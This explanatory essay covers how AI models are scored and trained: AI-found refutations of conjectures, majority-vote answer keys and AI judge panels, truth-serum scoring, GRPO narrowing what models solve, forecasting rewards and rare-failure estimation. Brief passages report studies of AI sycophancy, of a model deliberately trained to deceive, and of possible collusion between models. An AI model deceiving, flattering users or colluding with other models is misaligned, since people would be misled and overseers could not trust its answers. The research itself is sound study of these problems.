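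Scoring expected and unexpected findings separately could reveal large differences between models. Suppose most experts would guess 80% of the findings correctly and the other 20% wrongly. A model that is right about 95% of the expected findings and 25% of the unexpected ones scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%. A model that is right about 81% of each gets the same score, but it would be much more useful to a laboratory because it would often be right where the experts were wrong.

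*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) poses a similar problem about AI research, in which a model has to predict which of two competing ideas will perform better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even when they could look up related papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on such comparisons could match or beat leading ones.

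The main comparisons in both papers also combine expected and unexpected results. Researchers tend to publish ideas that worked, so a rule such as "the newer method wins" might do well on pairs from published papers. To show foresight, a model would have to correctly predict pairs that the rule gets wrong, without losing too much accuracy on the rest.

A tester could use an older language model to sort the results by how surprising they were. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how surprising a paper is. According to the paper, this fails if the model has already read the paper being measured, because a startling result would then look ordinary. The older model's training data would therefore have to end before the studies appeared.

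### When the accepted answer is wrong

A benchmark's answer key can only contain what people already know or believe. In 2026 AI systems refuted several well-known mathematical conjectures, and a key based on expert opinion would probably have marked at least some of those answers wrong.

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

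The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. It says that if a certain determinant calculated from the formulas is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had proved it false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) called the counterexample extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. One can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

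In October an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. One problem, 3SUM, asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The other asks for the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that the number of steps must grow essentially as n² for the first and n³ for the second. The proof lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the lower exponent by itself saves only about 1% of the steps, so the result is far more surprising than useful for everyday computing.

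Surprising claims normally need a lot of evidence, and a proof can provide it with little effort. Suppose mathematicians give a conjecture a 1% chance of being false, and a checking procedure accepts one bad refutation in a million. If a refutation passes, the odds that the conjecture is false rise from 1:99 to about 10,000:1.

Finding a proof can take decades, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from the ones before, which a computer can do if the proof is in a formal language. Checking also removes the reward for being contrarian. A model that disputes every conjecture gets credit only when it supplies a valid refutation, even if some of the other conjectures later turn out to be false. Rejecting its failed attempts takes a computer little time but can take nine mathematicians a long time.

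A valid proof shows that an answer is correct, but not how surprising it was. To measure the surprise, someone would have to ask specialists how likely they think each answer is before the result appears, since a refutation can look much less surprising once people understand it.

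## What happens when the answer key is the majority's opinion?

If an answer key records the majority's opinion, a model gets no credit for being right when the majority is wrong. Mathematicians can check a proof, but testers can't check the answers to many other questions that way, so they treat agreement as the truth.

### Tests that use agreement

On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The makers of a moral-judgment dataset may ask several people whether someone in a short story acted wrongly, and record the majority's verdict as the correct answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) describes AI judges as increasingly the default for evaluating AI systems in companies, which often combine several judges into a panel. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) proposes a test with no answer key, in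 which models rank one another's anonymous answers.

Suppose most labelers are right about 90 of 100 questions and wrong about the other ten. Model A always agrees with the majority, and model B is right every time:

| | Correct answers | Answers that match the key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 100 |
| Model B | 100 | 90 |

No set of weights can put B ahead, because A matches the key on every question where B does. If the tester counts each of the ten disputed questions nine times, B's score falls from 90% to 50%. The information score doesn't help either. If the baseline gives the key's wrong answer a probability of 80% and B gives it 1%, B loses 6.3 bits even though B is right.

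Sometimes the tester wants to measure the majority's opinion, for example which of two poems most readers prefer. A majority label still loses information, since a 55–45 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. The tester can keep that information by asking the model to predict the share of votes and scoring the prediction with a proper scoring rule.

Comparing models' answers can also give a minimum number of errors. Lenz Research asked five leading models to judge 1,000 claims and assumed that the most popular verdict was correct. The models disagreed on 67% of the claims, so at least one model was wrong on each of those, whichever verdict was correct. But the assumption is a poor way to decide which model was wrong, because a model that disagrees with the other four may be the only one that is right. If all five make the same mistake, the method counts no errors.

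### When a panel of judges loses its dissenters

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how AI judges treat a correct minority. In the study, a panel of models checked proposed answers and then debated them. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 answers, and the judges were split on 16 of those. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them.

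If each verdict was a simple yes or no, the dissenters were right in all 16 split cases. They won over the majority in two and abandoned the correct verdict in the other 14. Split votes had been a useful sign that a verdict needed checking, and the debate removed that sign. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed this loss, because the panel's accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Testers who use panels should therefore record the votes before the judges see one another's opinions.

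### Training a model on its own majority

Majority opinion can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The program often compares each answer with a verified one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, did without verified answers. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the key:

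reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common answer, 0 if it does not

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions without their answers, and it also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. It even beat the original model's majority vote, because the votes became more accurate as training went on.

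The method improved the model on AIME even though the vote initially chose the right answer for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain this by noting that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the voted answer and correctly received a reward of zero.

That 92% is a plain accuracy figure, and it has the same weakness as Finley's. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and in ten attempts the model answers 4 three times, 7 once, and six other wrong numbers once each. The vote chooses 4. Six of the ten rewards are correct, but each 4 earns a 1 and the 7 earns a 0, so training on this problem makes 4 more likely and 7 less likely. The overall improvement probably comes from problems where the vote is right, or becomes right because training on other problems has improved the model.

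Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong when a question has two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the answer the model gives more often is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that, by chance, a sample of votes favors the other answer. Then:

probability that the vote is wrong = B + (1 − 2B) × V

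Taking more votes reduces V but leaves B unchanged. The effect depends on whether the model is usually right about the question:

| Model's chance of being right | Vote of 5 is wrong | Vote of 65 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 5% |
| 40% | 68% | 95% |

More votes improve the labels in the first row and make them worse in the second. A tester who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell the rows apart, because about 60% of the votes agree in both.

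When a question has many possible answers, the vote can be right even if the model is usually wrong, provided its mistakes are scattered. Suppose no single wrong answer accounts for more than a third of the model's mistakes. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that any answer the model gives more than a third of the time must then be correct. But measuring how scattered the mistakes are requires knowing the right answers.

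Mistakes often cluster on the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, had models answer 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 200 times each. The most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong responses. On AIME problems, the most common answer was wrong up to 76% of the time, but the mistakes were more varied.

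Training on such votes can eliminate correct answers that the model used to give. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems while three small models trained this way. The models got worse on 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third.

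The comparison of 21.6% with 0.7% is somewhat unfair to the method because it leaves out problems that a model went from solving sometimes to solving reliably. Those problems account for much of the gain in average accuracy. But the average also hides losses. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 54% of the MATH-500 problems while its accuracy rose from 44% to 52%. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of them, since its majority answer was usually right from the start.

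One partial remedy is to give a small reward to any answer other than the winner that gets at least a quarter of the votes, while the result is still changing from step to step. This raised Llama's average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.6%. It keeps a correct minority answer in contention for longer, but it also rewards popular wrong answers.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a score that uses other people's answers without rewarding conformity. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

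Prelec's information score = log₂(actual share who gave the answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The formula resembles the information score for forecasts, with the crowd's prediction as the baseline, but it gives higher scores to answers that are more common than predicted, whether or not they are true.

The second part rewards good predictions. It is zero if a person predicts the shares exactly, and negative otherwise:

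prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log₂(person's predicted share / actual share)

In the standard version, a person's total is the sum of the two parts. Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) In an example from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 80% of people wrongly say "yes" and predict that 95% will agree with them. The other 20% know the capital, but also know that Philadelphia is more famous, and correctly predict that 80% will say "yes". Their scores in bits are:

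| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 80% | 92% | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| "No" | 20% | 6.6% | +1.60 | 0 | +1.60 |

The informed minority scores higher although nobody consulted an atlas.

Honest answers do best under this score because people treat their own view as evidence about other people's. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites a study in which about half of the students surveyed said they would wear a sign reading "Repent" around campus. Those students predicted that 61% of others would do the same, while the students who refused predicted 30%. Someone who holds a view therefore expects the rest of the crowd to underestimate how common it is, so giving that view looks like the best way to score well. Prelec showed that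 this holds even for people who believe they are in the minority, as long as the group is large, the others are honest and everyone started from the same assumptions.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule based on the same idea, which is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the Pennsylvania example, people predicted on average that 8% would answer "no", but 20% did, so the rule chooses "no".

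A numerical example from McCoy and Prelec shows how a majority of reasonable people can be wrong and why the rule corrects them. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. A clue that points to "yes" reaches 80% of people if the answer is "yes", but it also reaches 70% if the answer is "no". Anyone who gets the clue should think "yes" is 53% likely, and so will say "yes". If the answer is "no", 70% of people will therefore be wrong.

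Nobody is sure which answer is right, so everyone predicts a "yes" share between 70% and 80%, and the average prediction is about 75%. If only 70% then say "yes", "no" is more popular than predicted, while if 80% say "yes", that answer is more popular than predicted. The rule picks the correct answer in both cases.

The 2017 experiments covered US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and estimates of art prices. According to MIT, the rule produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. Informed minorities can therefore correct a useful share of a crowd's errors, though most of the errors remained in these experiments.

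The rule works only if some people know the answer and also realize that others don't. Suppose the 20% who know Pennsylvania's capital assume that nearly everyone else does, and predict that only 5% will say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" falls to 77%, below the actual 80%, so the rule picks Philadelphia. The rule also fails if a mistake is more widespread than people realize. If 40% believe a false rumor but the average prediction is 20%, the rumor is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it.

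### Do these methods work on language models?

An early test used a single model's probabilities in place of a crowd. Goel, in *On The Truthfulness of ‘Surprisingly Likely’ Responses of Large Language Models*, divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after only a question mark. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio, instead of the most probable one, raised LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 34% to 58%. That benchmark suits the method especially well because many of its questions have a popular wrong answer.

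Panels of models have done worse. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models and asked the models to predict how language models would answer. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and on questions about events after the models' training, all five did about as well as chance. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 80% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that an answer's surprising popularity can be a sign that it is wrong.

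In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of Prelec's method was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But all of them lowered the calibration error by 21% to 32%, so they may be more useful for estimating how far to trust a verdict than for choosing one.

The main difficulty is that models learn from much of the same text and so make many of the same mistakes. If that text often names Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, 90% of the models' answers might be "yes" while the models predict 85%. The rule would then select the wrong answer because "yes" was more common than predicted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a MATH question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Shared facts aren't the only cause of agreement, since some pairs of models still agreed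 noticeably more often than chance would predict when they had to pick A, B, C or D after reading a string of random characters.

Prelec's score has worked better for getting a model to report what it already believes. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used it to train a small model not to change its answers to please the user. The model answered each true-or-false question 64 times after reading the user's opinion, and each time also predicted how people would answer. On a test of 100 questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

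The training used no answer key, which also limits what it can achieve. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, and predicts that it will, scores zero and learns nothing. A model that reversed all its answers would score as well as an honest one, so the method must start with a mostly honest model.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a related method called peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers:

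score = log(probability of the other answer, given this one) − log(probability of the other answer)

A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates the two probabilities. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it with this reward. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the reward was about 60 times smaller. Ordinary AI judges were much worse at telling honest models from deceptive ones. When judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, they did worse than random guessing.

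These results show that the method can detect a deceptive minority. In the training experiment, only one of the four models supplying answers had instructions to deceive, so most of the answers were presumably honest. If most of the models shared a mistake, an answer that repeated it could help predict the others and earn a high score. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is close to the best strategy when the pool of models is large and diverse, but they leave collusion between models for future work.

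Diversity is hard to get from models trained on the same text. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest training models on separate data, or giving them search, tools or human feedback so they can check answers against something other than one another. They also suggest treating a model's prediction of broad agreement as a warning that a question needs such a check.

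## Does training on plain correctness suppress rare correct answers?

Training on plain correctness can make rare correct answers rarer, because the reward is usually the same for every correct answer, however unusual. When developers use a count of correct answers to train a model rather than just to rank it, the model may lose abilities that the count ignores. Training on majority votes can eliminate correct answers because the majority is sometimes wrong, but similar losses can occur even when the answer key is always right.

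### How GRPO weighs an answer

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers each question several times, often 8 to 32, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with its group:

weight = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

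Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If a share p of the group is correct, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives:

weight of a correct answer = √((1 − p) / p)

weight of a wrong answer = −√(p / (1 − p))

For a group of eight, the weights are:

| Correct answers | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
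|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none to weigh | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none to weigh |

GRPO therefore gives some credit for surprise, relative to the model's own success rate. A correct answer counts seven times as much when one in eight of the model's answers is right as when seven in eight are. Weighting by surprisal would make it count about 16 times as much (3 bits against 0.19). Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a hard question with one correct answer in 32, where the correct answer would have a weight of 5.6.

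The model learns nothing from a question it never solves. Every reward is zero, so no answer differs from the average and every answer gets zero weight in training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model most needs to learn something new from these questions.

GRPO also gives every correct answer to the same question equal weight, however unusual the answer is. Suppose that eight of 32 answers solve a problem by a familiar method, one solves it by an unusual method, and the rest are wrong. Each correct answer has a weight of 1.6, so the familiar method gets a total of 12.8 and the unusual one gets 1.6. If the familiar method works only on this type of problem and the unusual one would also solve harder problems, training mostly strengthens the less useful method.

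### A bonus for unlikely proofs

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studies this problem in theorem proving, where a computer checks every step and lucky guesses get no credit. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training with GRPO improved pass@k for up to 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original model.

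To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of 800 training problems by how likely the model was to write them before training. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They call this rank bias and suspect that it comes from the optimization procedure, since the GRPO formula itself doesn't favor likely proofs.

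Unlikely proofs matter most when a model gets many attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, by a fifth. If p was one half, pass@512 (the chance that at least one of 512 attempts is correct) was already almost 100% and can barely improve. If p was 1 in 512, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, although p rises by only 0.04 percentage points.

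He and colleagues corrected the bias by lowering the reward for likely proofs:

reward for a correct proof = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

G is the number of attempts, and the rank runs from 0 for the most likely attempt to G − 1 for the least likely. With 32 attempts, a correct proof earns 0.75 if it was the most likely and 0.99 if it was the least likely. Wrong proofs earn nothing. An unlikely proof earns at most about a third more than the most likely one, so an unusual method that fails more than a quarter of the time can't earn more on average than a familiar one that always works. This limits the incentive to gamble that arises when a tester divides the reward by the baseline probability.

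Updating the model more than once on each batch of answers also helped. GRPO stops raising an answer's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, so later updates concentrate on the unlikely answers that haven't yet reached the limit. The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved, with 32 attempts per theorem:

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
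| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Bonus for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Bonus and two updates | 8,065 |

The model saw each theorem only once, so it couldn't have memorized the proofs. The bonus increased the gain over the untrained model from 153 theorems to 316, and combining it with a second update raised the gain to 358. The revised versions also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty alone prevented the losses at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement.

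The advantage was less clear in a larger run. On miniF2F, a public set of theorems, the revised method solved 50.6% of the theorems with 128 attempts, compared with 51.2% for DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover and 49.2% for the untrained model. On theorems similar to those in training, it solved 88.8% and DeepSeek's prover solved 87.5%, but that gap was not much larger than the margins of error.

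A possible alternative to a bonus is to penalize wrong answers without rewarding correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites evidence that this improves results no matter how many attempts the model gets. The model can keep several correct methods because nothing in the reward favors the one it already uses most.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Losses also appear outside theorem proving. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions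 it could already reach but doesn't give it new ones.

Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls if training makes common successes more frequent and eliminates rare ones. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The training helps a user who sees only one answer, but a mathematician who can check hundreds of proofs automatically can no longer get a correct one for the second problem.

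A model with hundreds of attempts might also reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck can't explain much of the result there.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but dispute the conclusion that models learn nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still reduce the variety of the model's answers. When they tracked individual problems, they found that some the untrained model had failed in all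 256 attempts became solvable after training, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the overall score didn't show the gains.

Much of the loss came late in training, when average accuracy was barely improving. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that drop.

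Chen and colleagues also tried concentrating the training on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. Their method gives every wrong answer a negative weight even when the whole group fails, so the model can still learn what to avoid. It was the only method they tested that matched or beat the untrained model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 | Chen and colleagues' method, pass@256 |
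|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The AIME gain is only three problems out of 30. The method also does worse on the first attempt, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 against GRPO's 77.5%.

Another approach is to show the model solutions to a few problems it can't solve. Cai and colleagues gave five models worked solutions to about 20 problems in each of three rounds, followed by ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. But the effect of GRPO alone varied widely. On MATH-500, it raised one model's pass@256 from 91.7% to 96.4% and lowered another's from 73.6% to 55.4%.

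Luck may explain some apparently new abilities, but it can't explain most of Cai and colleagues' result. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so it may solve that problem in a second test without any training. But across the five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases became solvable, while only 38 solved cases became unsolved. Luck alone would have produced roughly equal numbers. The result does not show that correctness rewards were enough, because the teacher's solutions supplied information that the rewards did not.

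Stronger evidence that rewards alone can produce new strategies comes from an artificial task in which researchers knew everything the model had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to shorten strings of letters one step at a time. They then trained it with GRPO on problems, 40% of which were too long to solve one step at a time within its output limit. Before GRPO, it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several steps into one. For example, when the rules allowed "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a".

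Another method trained the model only to imitate its own successful answers. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because it learned to copy everything in those answers, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compared successes with failures, which discouraged steps that were more common in the failures. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits.

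Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training mostly makes them more frequent. If it knows every step but can't yet combine them, training can teach it to do so, as long as it occasionally succeeds by chance. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples of combined steps was enough for them to start improving. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models can learn behavior they almost never showed before, if the reward is correct and gives feedback often enough.

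Several other 2026 results that favor trained models used too few attempts to contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that trained models lead when the number of attempts is small. In *KARL* (2026), a trained research agent did better in two attempts than the original model did in 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains at both one attempt and 32 when developers apply reinforcement learning early, before the usual training on worked examples. On factual questions in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), trained models led clearly up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number approached 256. This suggests that training mainly made facts the model already knew easier to recall.

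The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues made. Standard training on correctness often reduces the range of problems a model can solve in hundreds of attempts, but it can also create new abilities, and developers can avoid much of the loss. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) also warns that a higher pass@k doesn't prove that training preserved what the original model could do. For example, if a model used to know five proofs of a theorem and now knows only one, pass@k can still count the theorem as solved.

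### Rewarding probabilities

For forecasts, developers can replace right-or-wrong rewards with a proper scoring rule. All proper rules favor honest probabilities, but they can still produce different models, because training is limited and the rules give different amounts of feedback. If a model forecasts an event at 1% in one attempt and 10% in another, and the event happens, the two rewards differ by 0.17 under the Brier score. That is slightly less than the 0.20 difference between forecasts of 40% and 60%. Under the log score, the difference between 1% and 10% is nearly six times as large as the difference between 40% and 60%. The log score therefore trains a model much more strongly to distinguish rare events from very rare ones.

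Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested five rules. The researchers, who include Philip Tetlock, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Apart from the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two "beta" rules, one that emphasizes low probabilities and one that emphasizes probabilities near 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and lower is better in both columns:

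| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the model. Always stating the test set's base rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204, so the best training more than doubled the untrained model's advantage over that baseline.

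The rule centered on 50% did worst of the five on both measures, probably because it barely distinguishes between low probabilities. When an event happens, the rule's rewards for forecasts of 1% and 10% differ by only about one ten-thousandth as much as its rewards for forecasts of 40% and 60%. Most events in the data did not happen, so a model had to learn to use low probabilities well.

The main comparison used one training run per rule, which is too few to separate the closest results. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the log reward had a slightly better average even on the Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Its advantage in calibration was larger, at 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the study, sells forecasting models and produced the questions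 with its own software. It has an interest in showing that such training works, but no obvious reason to favor either scoring rule.

Turtel and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of a model's forecasts for an event are 10% and half are 20%, and the true chance is 15%. If the event happens, the Brier rewards are −0.81 and −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.085. If it doesn't happen, they are −0.01 and −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Dividing by these standard deviations gives feedback from the event about a sixth of the weight of feedback from the non-event. The earlier formula for weights that depend on the outcome then gives a best report of about 3%. The same division gives extra credit for hard mathematics questions, but here it would teach the model to understate the risk.

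Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, proved a general version of this result for questions with any number of outcomes. In their experiments with an AI agent that used news searches to forecast events, dividing by the standard deviation made the agent's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top choice was right. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

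Levy tried to reduce the noise in training by rewarding forecasts for being close to the market price, whatever the outcome. A correct forecast of one in six for a die roll never gets the highest possible reward if it is scored on a single roll, but it does if it is scored against the probability itself. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a market-price reward penalizes a model for using information that the price doesn't reflect. If the market price is 10% and the model has good reason to forecast 40%, its reward is 0.33 bits lower than if it had copied the price. The penalty is the same even if the event happens, in which case the information score would have given the model 2 bits of credit.

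## How can a test measure failures that almost never happen?

Testers need either an enormous number of tests or a way to make a failure more common by a known amount to measure one that almost never happens. Calculating an average safety score provides neither. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 uses and another once in a million. On a test of 1,000 uses, the first has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second a 99.9% chance, so both will probably get perfect scores. With a million uses a day, the first fails about 100 times a day and the second about once.

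Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, with no randomness. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

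(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 / n.

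The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles. Repeating prompts doesn't help much. If a model responds to each prompt consistently, 1,000 answers to ten prompts amount to only ten tests, and up to 26% of all prompts could still cause failures.

### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling needs fewer tests because it samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the original model gives an answer x with probability p(x) and the altered model gives it with probability q(x), the estimate is:

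failure rate = (sum of p(x) / q(x) over the harmful answers) / number of answers sampled

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives it one time in five. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would probably see no failures and could say only that the rate was below 0.6%.

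Angell and colleagues created their altered models by adjusting the original's internal activity. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which most commercial developers don't publish.

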